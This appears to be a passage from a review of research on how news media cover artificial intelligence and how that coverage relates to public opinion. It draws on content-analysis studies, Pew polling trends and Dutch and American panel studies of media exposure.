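Suppose two coders each label 80 of 100 headlines positive and 20 negative. If they assigned the labels at random, they would disagree on about 32 headlines. If they actually disagree on 16, alpha is 1 − 16/32 = 0.5, a poor score even though they agreed on 84.

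For large collections, researchers now often have a language model do the classifying and compare a sample of its answers with human ones. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's finds that are correct) with recall (the share of the true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 articles warn about job losses and a model picks out 100, of which 60 are right, it scores 0.6. Its total is correct even though 40 of its picks are wrong. Such a model could estimate the overall amount of coverage fairly well but mislead a researcher comparing left-wing and right-wing outlets if it makes more mistakes on one side.

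### Coverage before ChatGPT

Fast and Horvitz analysed New York Times articles about AI from 1986 to 2016. According to Biały and colleagues, the study found largely optimistic coverage in the earlier decades and more critical reporting later. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) adds that the study documented growing concern about losing control of AI, as well as hope for benefits in areas such as health care. The newspaper was therefore printing fears about control years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

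Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets and found that the largest group of sources came from industry. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products (such as running shoes and sex robots), announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* (2018). One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a company proposed to solve.

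Accounts of the study differ on what its best-known figure, 33%, measures. The Reuters Institute wrote that 33% of the articles relied on industry sources, while Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, gives 33% as industry's share of all individual sources. By either account, industry supplied nearly twice as many sources as universities did. Brennen pointed out that news organisations had been cutting specialist science and technology reporters. A general reporter with little time can quickly turn a press release into a story, so companies could dominate the news without any news owner wanting them to.

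Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, tracked how the topics of AI coverage changed in 3,098 articles that the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo published between January 2010 and May 2021. A program scored the words in each article, with higher scores for words common in that article but rare in the others, and sorted articles with similar scores into 14 groups. Nguyen and Hekman named each group based on its ten most typical words. For example, they chose the name Automation of Labour for a group whose typical words included "job", "employment" and "productivity". Two people also classified 210 articles by hand, and agreement among them and the program was 0.82 (alpha).

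The table gives some of the groups, with the share of articles in each that referred to biased data or to surveillance:

| Group | Articles | Biased data | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in Culture | 691 | 22% | 14% |
| AI and Research | 564 | 31% | 16% |
| Automated Services and Products | 298 | 19% | 35% |
| AI and Governance | 294 | 69% | 60% |
| AI Technology Development | 179 | 11% | 12% |
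| AI Weapons | 110 | 55% | 38% |
| Automation of Labour | 93 | 40% | 15% |

The number of governance articles grew from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019, which is the best evidence of when these outlets began to treat AI as a political question. Job losses, now a major topic in arguments about AI, were the main subject of only 3% of the articles.

Nguyen and Hekman call their groups frames, but most are closer to topics. An article about software that finds tumours and one about the radiologists it may replace could both fall into the health care group, although they frame the software differently. The risk counts come from word lists, so an article might count as referring to biased data whether it accused a program of discrimination or praised it for reducing it.

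A few reporters wrote much of the coverage studied. Cade Metz wrote nearly 200 of the articles, about one in six of those from Wired and the New York Times, the two outlets he wrote for. One reporter's judgement, or his move to another publication, could therefore noticeably change an outlet's coverage even if its owner and readers stayed the same.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal printed few articles about AI risks before 2016 and has covered them persistently since.

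### A general habit or a campaign about AI

American newspapers were already printing a good deal of criticism of AI when ChatGPT appeared. Piper and Pearman tried to find out whether this caution was specific to AI or typical of how North American newspapers cover most things.

Piper and Pearman searched 12 English-language outlets for articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence". Four outlets were North American: the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Canada's Globe and Mail. The others were in China, India and the Middle East. The search produced 48,201 articles, including false matches such as stories about Air India. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to list the three central topics of each article, and kept the 8,924 articles that had AI as one of the three. For comparison, they drew 4,000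 articles at random from the rejected ones, 1,000 for each region.

GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then classified the tone of every article, wrote its moral in one sentence and reduced the moral to a few keywords. Words such as "risk", "safety", "privacy" and "responsibility" counted as caution, and words such as "progress", "growth" and "opportunity" counted as innovation.

In North America, 33.1% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8% of the comparison articles. In the other three regions, 12.8% to 14.7% of the AI articles and 14.9% to 24.5% of the comparison articles were negative.

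North American outlets' AI articles were nearly 8 points less gloomy than their other articles, which suggests that their editors were not campaigning against AI. The gap between North America and the other regions was also roughly as wide for the comparison articles (16 to 26 points) as for the AI articles (18 to 20 points). The simplest explanation is that North American journalists look for conflict and failure in most subjects, including AI.

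The articles' morals support this explanation. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI articles than in those from elsewhere, but only 5.0 points more common once Piper and Pearman allowed for tone. Tone alone can produce such a gap. For example, if 80% of negative articles and 40% of other articles in every region had a cautionary moral, such morals would appear in 53.2% of articles in a region where 33% are negative and 45.6% in a region where 14% are negative. The regions would differ by 7.6 points even though articles of the same tone were equally likely to have a cautionary moral in both.

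The remaining 5 points probably reflect some extra caution about AI. The gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when Piper and Pearman left out each newspaper in turn, so no single outlet accounts for it.

Adjusting for tone cannot rule out a campaign, however, because newspapers campaigning against AI would print articles that were negative as well as cautionary, and the adjustment would remove much of that evidence. The case for a general habit therefore depends mainly on the comparison articles. But the models were asked how each article portrayed AI, even when AI was not its subject. If an article about a school budget mentioned AI once, a model might have judged that one sentence or the whole article. To the extent that the models judged single sentences, the 40.8% shows how passing mentions portrayed AI, not how gloomy North American news is in general.

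North American coverage may also look negative partly because some of the coverage it is compared with is unusually positive. One of the outlets from the other regions was China Daily, which the Chinese state owns, and Biały and colleagues cite a study that found almost no risk framing in state-aligned Chinese media.

Paluch's (2026) master's thesis, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, analysed 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets with a program that counts positive and negative words. The tone became more negative by about a fifth of a standard deviation over the seven years, with similar changes in left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. Language about the future became slightly more positive, mainly in centrist outlets. Neither trend showed a clear overall change in the month after ChatGPT's release.

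One political camp does not appear to have caused the slow decline, since it occurred on all sides. But Paluch collected only articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence", so he missed those that mentioned ChatGPT without using the phrase, and these probably became more common towards the end of the study period.

### Tone in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies disagree about how negative AI coverage is, largely because they examined different things:

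| Study | What the researchers judged | Period | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper and Pearman, North America | Whole articles | 2022–2024 | 33% |
| Piper and Pearman, other regions | Whole articles | 2022–2024 | 13–15% |
| Vestergaard and colleagues, national news media | Headlines and subheadings | 2025 | 34% |
| Vestergaard and colleagues, trade media | Headlines and subheadings | 2025 | 11% |

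Danish coverage of AI was 47% positive and 21% negative overall. Articles about efficiency and costs were 72% positive, and national newspapers devoted a larger share of their space to employees and regulation than trade magazines did. Readers of a trade magazine and readers of a national newspaper would therefore have got quite different impressions of the same companies and technology.

Articles labeled negative are not always critical of AI. Of the 27 Danish articles about companies that used little or no AI, 78% were labeled negative, and these made up about a fifth of all the negative articles. One headline in this group, "Companies in Zealand are lagging behind on AI", treats the lack of AI as the problem.

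Headlines alone look much less negative. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* examined 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and reports that 18.3% were positive and 5.1% negative, which leaves about three quarters neutral. Many headlines only announce an event, and criticism may come later in the article.

CARMA, which analyses media coverage for public relations professionals, has studied the widest range of outlets. Its *Hype, hope or harm?* covers 12,000 articles from 500 outlets in 37 markets in 2025, and 57% of the coverage was optimistic, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust*. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of individual companies and Anthropic 4%, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. In 2026 CARMA reported that signs of trust in AI in the news had fallen from 35% to 26%, according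 to Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds*.

AI news does not seem to have been overwhelmingly negative, since positive articles outnumbered negative ones in the Danish media and in the collection of headlines. The most negative coverage appeared in large general newspapers.

### Which dangers, and for whom

Two outlets can be equally negative about AI for different reasons. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looked at which AI harms outlets reported in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o identified 12,385 articles that described harm from AI and sorted the harms into seven kinds, agreeing well with human coders (an F1 score of 0.90).

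Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles, 37.3% of the American ones and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Malicious uses, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, appeared most often in Australia and Britain, at about 38%, and least often in the United States, at 31.1%.

Within the United States, Allaham and colleagues grouped outlets using the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses their political leanings. The table gives the share of articles in each group that described each kind of harm:

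| Harm | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-wing outlets did, but the two groups focused on different victims. Right-wing outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted the founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported that mortgage software discriminated against applicants of colour, and that police had wrongly arrested a pregnant woman because of a facial recognition error.

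These differences might help explain why pessimism about AI does not seem to follow party lines. Conservative and progressive readers may both be learning that AI threatens people like them. Both would give the same answer if a survey asked only whether they were worried, although they might want opposite things from a regulator. But the right-wing group contained only about 460 articles, so one or two outlets that published many articles could account for much of the pattern.

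Coverage of AI's harms seldom mentioned extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) extended the work to 27 countries. Among articles that described any harm, 50.6% mentioned economic, political or other harms to society, 7.2% mentioned threats to humanity's existence, and 1.9% mentioned environmental harms. Existential threats appeared in under 3% of all the articles collected. Right-wing outlets mentioned them more often than left-wing ones, at 9.1% against 6.8%. This difference is too small to trust fully, because GPT-4o's labels scored only 0.60 overall against those of human coders on this more detailed set of categories. The human coders agreed with each other almost perfectly (an alpha of 0.97), so most of the error came from the model.

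### Too close to companies, too alarmed, too fixed on elites

Some technologists think AI journalism is far too alarmed. Nielsen recalls that Zachary Lipton, then a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "sensationalised crap". The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt describes an "AI panic" in which journalists emphasize the risk of extinction and divert attention from present problems. The small share of articles about extinction is evidence against this as a description of the news in general. It is weaker evidence against a complaint about prominence, because the studies that measured this share count a front-page story the same as a brief item inside.

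Nielsen, who directed the Reuters Institute, thinks the larger problem is that journalists take companies' claims at face value. He cites a review of 30 studies that mostly found positive evaluations and economic framing, and Canadian research that found few critical voices in established media. Most of this evidence, like the 2018 British study, predates ChatGPT. By contrast, *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) examined three high-profile American dailies and found a cautious tone and more emphasis on current uses than on speculation about the future.

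The same study found that articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Relying on companies as sources may make coverage more positive, but the type of story may explain the link instead. A product launch is usually good news, and the company is often the only source.

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen also found less hype than critics supposed when they studied AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts and reported struggles over it among governments, companies, experts and citizens, but treated its arrival as unavoidable. Magalhães argues that this served the interests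 of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. If he is right, even frightening articles can help these companies by implying that nobody can stop AI.

His complaint is partly about who gets to speak, and the Swedish opinion pages offer some evidence on that. Of the 74 articles that Bruinsma and colleagues analysed, academics wrote 31, people from industry 15, politicians 14, and members of non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and people from industry wrote the other four together.

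These writers disagreed about the dangers. The computer scientists wrote 15 articles, 13 of them about near-term risks such as biased facial recognition and none about existential or other long-term risks. The 11 articles warning of long-term risks came mostly from mathematicians, economists and philosophers, and one mathematician wrote four of them. Nine of the politicians' 14 articles did not argue that AI posed any risk.

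Bruinsma and colleagues write that most of the 74 articles had no central argument about risk, but their own figures show that 42 had one. Opinion pages exaggerate the role of academics because editors invite experts to write for them. The sources reporters choose for news stories are better evidence of whom newspapers listen to.

A single story can support all three criticisms, even though they seem to conflict. When a newspaper reports Dario Amodei's warning about white-collar jobs, for example, the story is alarming, comes from a company and gives space to a powerful man.

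### What counting articles leaves out

If a third of a newspaper's AI articles are negative, the newspaper may be unfair to AI, or it may have had that much bad news to report. Outlets can also differ in tone because they cover different events. None of these studies matched articles event by event, so they do not show whether any outlet is slanted.

Article counts are also a poor measure of what people read. A story on a site with 200 visitors counts as much as one that two million people saw. The mix of articles also depends on which ones researchers can access. Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles on their final list, partly because many were behind paywalls. Their results describe mainly free news, and subscribers may have read something quite different.

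Researchers cannot tell from published articles why an editor chose them or what the editor left out. In the Bovitz, Druckman and Lupia model, the decisive step may be an editor's choice to drop a story, which a count of published articles would miss.

To find such omissions, researchers would need to compare each outlet's reporting with a list of AI accidents and successes compiled from sources outside the news. The AI Incident Database, the best-known list of accidents, would not work because many of its entries come from newspaper articles, so it is likely to miss the same accidents that reporters missed.

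## AI opinion set beside AI coverage: trends and linked panels

American pollsters have repeated some questions about AI often enough to show roughly when public opinion changed. Comparing that timing with news coverage narrows the possible explanations a little. A few researchers have followed the same people over time, in one case matching their opinions with the articles in the outlets they use.

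### When American opinion changed

Since 2021 Pew Research Center has asked American adults how they feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". The figures are percentages:

| Year | Mainly excited | Mainly concerned | Both in equal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 37 | 45 |
| 2022 | 15 | 38 | 46 |
| 2023 | 10 | 52 | 36 |
| 2024 | 11 | 51 | 38 |
| 2025 | 10 | 50 | 38 |
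| 2026 | 9 | 52 | 37 |

The concerned share gained 15 points, 14 of them between the surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the latest survey, which had 3,488 respondents, so the small changes since 2023 could be due to chance.

Even an outlet that reached every adult would have had eight months to persuade 14 of the 62 people in every 100 who were not yet mainly concerned about AI. A slow change in tone, like the one Paluch found between 2018 and 2024, is therefore a poor explanation. The amount of AI news is a more plausible one. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave journalists a new subject and readers something to try themselves.

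Opinion changed after 2023, even though this series stayed flat. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults that October. More Americans were worried that AI was moving too fast, and many more expected it to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years. The older question measures only which feeling is stronger, so someone who went from uneasy to alarmed would give the same answer both times.

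Trends are reliable only when the same pollster repeats the same question. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63% held that view in February 2026, while 19% called the pace about right and 2% too slow. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% in an autumn poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. Together, the two figures would suggest that opinion held steady that year, but Park found growing worry about the pace.

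The answer options also affect poll results. Roser notes that when pollsters include a middle option, many people take it, and that only 9% chose the positive answer in both Gallup's and Pew's surveys. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, asked people to pick between two opposing statements, and 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose, while 36% agreed that it would help them find more of it. Many of that 36% might have chosen a middle answer if the survey had offered one.

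### What followed the warnings of 2023

Two famous warnings about AI came out between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In May the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed the statement.

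The timing is consistent with the warnings having caused the rise. Pew asked its question again about four months after the letter and two months after the statement, within the delay that Stone and McCombs found for agenda-setting. But millions of people tried ChatGPT in the same period, and newspapers also wrote about cheating in schools and the future of office work. Pew did not ask the question between the two surveys, so the whole rise could have happened in January or February, before either warning.

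Warnings of extinction alone probably did not cause the rise, because few articles about AI mentioned that danger and the headlines about catastrophe that Hoes and Gilardi tested had only a small effect.

A Dutch study surveyed people closer in time to the events. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) asked a panel four times in 2023 whether ChatGPT would make society worse (1) or better (7). The average was 3.58 in January and February, 3.32 in March and April, 3.54 in July and August, and 3.59 in September and October. Opinion dipped around the time of the open letter and had recovered by the summer, after the statement on extinction.

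Even the dip may partly reflect a change in who was answering. The researchers asked this question only of people who had heard of ChatGPT, and that group grew from 56% to 73% of the panel between the first two surveys. If the original 56% had kept their average of 3.58 and the additional 17% had averaged 3.0, the overall average would have fallen to about 3.45, which would explain about half of the dip.

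Internet search data could help date the American change. Google Trends reports a term's daily or weekly share of all searches, scaled so that the highest point is 100. If searches about AI and jobs were already climbing in January 2023, some of the worry probably came before the warnings. If searches about AI and extinction jumped in the week of the letter and fell back by April, the warning caught people's attention only briefly.

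A web search shows curiosity, not necessarily fear, and many people who type "ChatGPT" just want to open it. Search data also cannot separate the effect of an event from the effect of its coverage when both happen on the same day. They are most useful for testing agenda-setting, where researchers want to measure attention.

### Rising trust and falling trust signals

The media-monitoring firm CARMA compared trust signals in the news, which fell from 35% to 26%, with opinion in 19 countries, where the share of people who trust AI rose from 26% to 30%. If both figures are right, coverage and opinion moved in opposite directions, which would be odd if either closely followed the other.

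The comparison uses only two points in time, so it gives one change in coverage and one change in opinion. That is too few for a lead-lag test, which needs dozens of observations. Falling trust in the news might also still reach the public a year later.

The average across countries can also hide differences between them. If trust rose by 10 points in eight of the 19 countries and stayed the same in the other eleven, the average would rise by about 4 points. Americans could be growing more worried while the international average improved. Trust and concern can also rise together. A man may trust a chatbot's advice on fixing his boiler more than he did last year and also worry more about AI's effect on his daughter's job.

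The third difficulty is the measure of coverage. A percentage of people and a percentage of news items are different quantities, so it means little that the news started 9 points above the public. The fall from 35% to 26% is informative only if CARMA's analysts applied the same definition of a trust signal to a similar mix of outlets in both years. CARMA also sells media analysis, and a gap between the news and the public gives clients a reason to buy it. The result is a good reason not to assume that coverage and opinion must move together, but it is weak evidence about which influences the other.

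### A Dutch panel in ChatGPT's first year

Dubèl and colleagues examined whether the news would start a moral panic about ChatGPT, meaning a short period of intense public alarm that exaggerates a threat. Many sociologists blame the news media for such panics, but few have compared people's opinions with what the newspapers they read print.

The researchers collected 2,056 Dutch articles that mentioned ChatGPT between January and October 2023 from some of the country's most-read newspapers and news sites. A language model classified each sentence naming ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative towards it. Its agreement with a human coder on 100 sentences was 0.78 (alpha).

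They also surveyed the same people repeatedly. In the first survey, respondents reported how many days a week they used each outlet. For each later survey, the researchers calculated how much ChatGPT news a person had probably met in the previous four weeks:

Amount of exposure = ln(Σ days of use × number of ChatGPT articles)

The sum covers all the outlets a person uses, and ln is the natural logarithm, which keeps a few very heavy readers from dominating the results. To measure exposure to a particular tone, they multiplied each outlet's term by the share of sentences with that tone before summing.

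Take an invented reader who buys a newspaper five days a week and looks at a news site every day:

| | Days of use | ChatGPT articles | Days × articles | Negative sentences | Neutral sentences | Positive sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 5 | 20 | 100 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| News site | 7 | 6 | 42 | 10% | 70% | 20% |

Her total is 142, and ln(142) is 4.96. The panel's average in the first ChatGPT survey was 3.86, with a standard deviation of 1.79, so she is about 0.6 standard deviations above average. Her negative exposure is 100 × 0.3 + 42 × 0.1 = 34.2. Her positive exposure is 28.4, and her neutral exposure is 79.4.

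The first result concerns awareness and does not involve the tone of coverage. Among people who had not heard of ChatGPT in the previous survey, the researchers' model predicts that 49% of those with average exposure would learn of it by the next one, compared with 45% of those one standard deviation below average and 54% of those one above. The hypothetical reader would have about a 52% chance.

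These estimates control for age, gender, education, television news, use of YouTube, Twitter and TikTok, optimism about technology, and skill in finding information online. The gap between people with higher and medium education was about five times the effect of one standard deviation of news exposure. Over the ten months, awareness rose from 56% to 88% of the panel, while the number of ChatGPT articles per outlet fell slightly. Many people probably heard of ChatGPT from colleagues, children or friends.

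Second, exposure did not change people's views of ChatGPT. People who saw more negative sentences did not come to expect a worse effect on society, and people who saw more positive ones did not clearly come to expect a better one. Dubèl and colleagues also found that strongly worded or strongly opinionated coverage did not make people expect ChatGPT to have a larger effect.

The estimates are precise enough to rule out large effects. For negative exposure, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to +0.07 standard deviations of opinion for each standard deviation of exposure. The lower end is only about 0.12 points on the seven-point scale. The pessimistic mock article of 2024 had an effect more than five times as large on a scale of the same length, but everyone in that group read the article and answered straight afterwards.

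The estimates cannot rule out small effects that build up. Heavy readers also see more sentences of every tone, which makes it hard to separate the effects of positive and negative ones.

Dubèl and colleagues found no sign of a panic. Coverage did not become more negative, and they report that views of ChatGPT's effect on society became slightly more positive over time. That rise may depend on the starting point. Their model predicts each answer from the previous one, so it cannot use the first answers and starts from the low point in March and April. The plain averages of these views at the beginning and end of the year were almost identical.

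### What the Dutch exposure score misses

The score counts what a person could have read, so somebody who buys the newspaper for the football gets the same score as somebody who reads every technology story. Respondents also estimated their own habits, and only once, in the first survey. If a reader cancelled her subscription in April because AI stories alarmed her, her October score would still include the newspaper.

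The four-week window also leaves gaps. The third ChatGPT survey ran in July and August, about four months after the second, so the window probably missed coverage of the May statement on extinction. The researchers controlled for how much television news people watched, but did not analyse what the bulletins contained.

Many respondents also dropped out. The researchers recruited 2,216 people, of whom 1,128 took part in the last survey. The sample left after quality checks fell from 1,212 in the first ChatGPT survey to 750 in the last. The respondents came from an online panel, whose members may be more open to technology than the average Dutch adult. The surveys themselves may also have raised awareness of ChatGPT, because asking people about it tells them that it exists.

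The study's largest limitation may be its timing, because Dutch news about ChatGPT in 2023 was steady in tone and became more neutral. Readers of different outlets therefore saw fairly similar coverage, and a study cannot detect the effect of alarming news if few people saw much more of it than others did. Dubèl and colleagues acknowledge that, without a panic, they could not test whether the news drives one.

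They suggest that a panic might still come once AI's effects on children are more obvious, because earlier panics were often about young people. Park's finding that many more Americans expect AI to harm school education fits that suggestion, but it comes from another country and does not show that the news caused this expectation.

### Technology news and support for AI in 2020

An earlier American panel gave a different result. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) followed up the framing experiment that Bingaman and colleagues ran in March 2020, surveying 1,205 of its 1,936 participants again in September and October. Participants reported in March how often they followed technology news, and both surveys measured their support for AI on the experiment's index from 0 to 4.

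People who followed technology news almost every day became more supportive than those who rarely did, by about 0.3 points, or 7 or 8% of the scale. The difference is modest, but similar in size to the 0.22-point gap that opened between men and women over the same months.

Brewer and colleagues attribute the result to the content of the news. They analysed 114 stories about AI from two newspapers and six television networks. About 55% presented AI as social progress, and 33% presented it as a danger that people might not be able to control, which they call the Pandora's box frame. They reason that people who see more news move towards whichever frame appears in it more often.

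If so, regular followers of technology news should have become more negative than other people where coverage later became more negative. Nobody appears to have tested this. It would be a better test than the 2020 result, because a general liking for technology would push these followers toward more positive views.

The public was already gloomier than the news in 2020. When researchers asked people what first came to mind about AI, 13% mentioned a Pandora's box kind of danger, 9% mentioned progress, and 11% mentioned science fiction, often the Terminator films. People who followed technology news were more likely than others to mention progress, and also more likely to mention danger. Because news coverage was mostly favourable, much of the fear evidently did not come from its balance.

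Dubèl and colleagues counted articles about ChatGPT in the outlets each person used, while Brewer and colleagues asked how often people followed technology news of any kind. Brewer and colleagues did not record which outlets people used, so their panel is not a linkage study. Someone who read about new phones every morning would score high on their measure even if she never read about AI. Dubèl and colleagues also accounted for optimism about technology, which may be part of what Brewer and colleagues' measure captured.

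The link between party and opinion about AI may also have changed since 2020. In the American panel, support for AI among strong Republicans fell by about 0.24 points relative to strong Democrats. Whether people called themselves liberal or conservative made no clear difference. By 2026, according to Fortune, pessimism about AI did not vary by party.

### Controlling for earlier opinions

Both panels try to deal with the fact that people choose their news. They predict each person's later opinion partly from the same person's earlier opinion, which statisticians call a lagged control:

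Later opinion = *a* + *b*₁ × earlier opinion + *b*₂ × news exposure + other characteristics + error

Suppose technology enthusiasts read technology news and rate AI at 3, while other people don't read it and rate AI at 2. In a single survey, the news would seem to raise ratings by a full point. With the lagged control, *b*₂ reflects only differences in later opinion between people who started with the same opinion. If nobody's opinion changes, *b*₂ should be zero.

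In practice it may not be, because survey answers are imprecise. The same person may answer 2 one day and 3 another. If only 80% of the variation in answers within each group is real, the equation will carry forward only 80% of the original one-point gap. The remaining 0.2 points will then look like an effect of the news, though nobody has changed their mind. In the American panel, regular followers of technology news were already about 0.3 points more supportive in March, after allowing for other characteristics. The same error could therefore account for roughly 0.1 of the 0.3 points that Brewer and colleagues attribute to the news.

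Lagged controls also cannot account for people whose opinions were already changing. Two women may both rate AI at 2 in March, but one has just become interested in it and started reading about it. She will rate it higher in September whether or not the articles persuaded her. Events between the surveys create a similar problem. People who followed technology news in 2020 may have been more likely to work from home during the pandemic, and may have grown fonder of technology as a result.

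The method can also hide real effects. Any effect the news had before the first survey is already included in the earlier opinion, which the equation treats as the starting point. By January 2023 more than half of the Dutch panel had heard of ChatGPT, and many had presumably formed a first impression. If the news influenced people mainly when they formed that impression, Dubèl and colleagues would have missed most of the effect.

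A small estimate may also understate the effect of a lasting habit. In the Dutch study, the estimate for positive news was 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. About 65% of an opinion carried over from one survey to the next. If the 0.04 were real, someone who kept the same reading habits would gain 0.04 by the first survey, 0.066 by the second and eventually about 0.11 (0.04 / 0.35).

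### News, personal use, work and conversation

People can also judge AI by using it. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of American adults in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Pew's measure of concern stayed almost level over a similar period, at 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Using AI could still have reassured some people without visibly changing Pew's figure. If half of the 13 new users in every 100 adults were worried and a fifth of those lost their worry, the national figure would fall by only 1.3 points, which is less than the survey's margin of error.

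Users seem happier with their own experience of AI than with its prospects. Most told Rainie and Anderson that AI had helped them, for instance by teaching them new things. Yet 69% of adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people. One explanation is that people know their own experience directly but learn about society from others, including journalists. If this fully explained the difference, the news would mainly affect opinions about society.

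Some of the worry, however, comes from using chatbots. Of the users, 51% said they sometimes felt lazy or took easy shortcuts with chatbots, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on them, and 22% had felt manipulated. People who notice these effects in themselves may expect worse in others, even if they have read no coverage of AI.

Age complicates the explanation further. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally. Pew Research Center reported in August 2026 that their concern was still rising and that worry about job losses was growing among Americans generally. Young people looking for a first job may have good personal reasons to worry, but even someone who sees AI doing part of her own work depends on other people's accounts to know whether companies across the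 country are laying people off.

Comparing opinions on different AI topics could help separate the effects of news from those of experience. Students and their parents can see what chatbots do to homework, but hardly anyone can see how much electricity a chatbot uses, except perhaps people who live near a data centre. Opinions about AI and the environment should therefore depend more on what people read and watch. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment supports this, since one paragraph changed views of AI's environmental effect by 10 to 15% of the scale. Park reports that young adults are driving the rise in concern about both the environment and education. If the news or social media caused any of the recent worry, the evidence is most likely to be found in concern about the environment.

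People's jobs give them a material interest in AI and may also determine what news they notice. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten Americans think the government should make it a priority to protect workers and to keep AI under human control. An AI company's warning about office jobs probably means more to a working accountant than to a retired one, even if they read the same newspaper. An average effect for all readers would hide that difference.

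Conversation seems to influence opinion about AI partly by changing the effect of news. In Brewer and colleagues' panel, talking about technology did not by itself predict a change in support for AI. Among people who followed technology news closely, however, regular talkers were predicted to end up at 2.70 in support and those who never talked about technology at 2.36. Among science fiction fans, regular talkers were predicted to end up lower, at 1.77 compared with 2.65. These predictions are for people at the extremes, and the combinations of talk and media use together explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in support. Still, for people who rarely talked about technology and rarely watched science fiction, following technology news made almost no difference.

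If people pass the news on to each other, linkage studies will understate its influence. A man who reads none of the outlets in the Dutch study would have an exposure score of zero, even if his wife told him about every ChatGPT article in her newspaper. The researchers would then be comparing her with someone who had received much of the same news, so the gap between their opinions would be smaller than the newspaper's effect on them.
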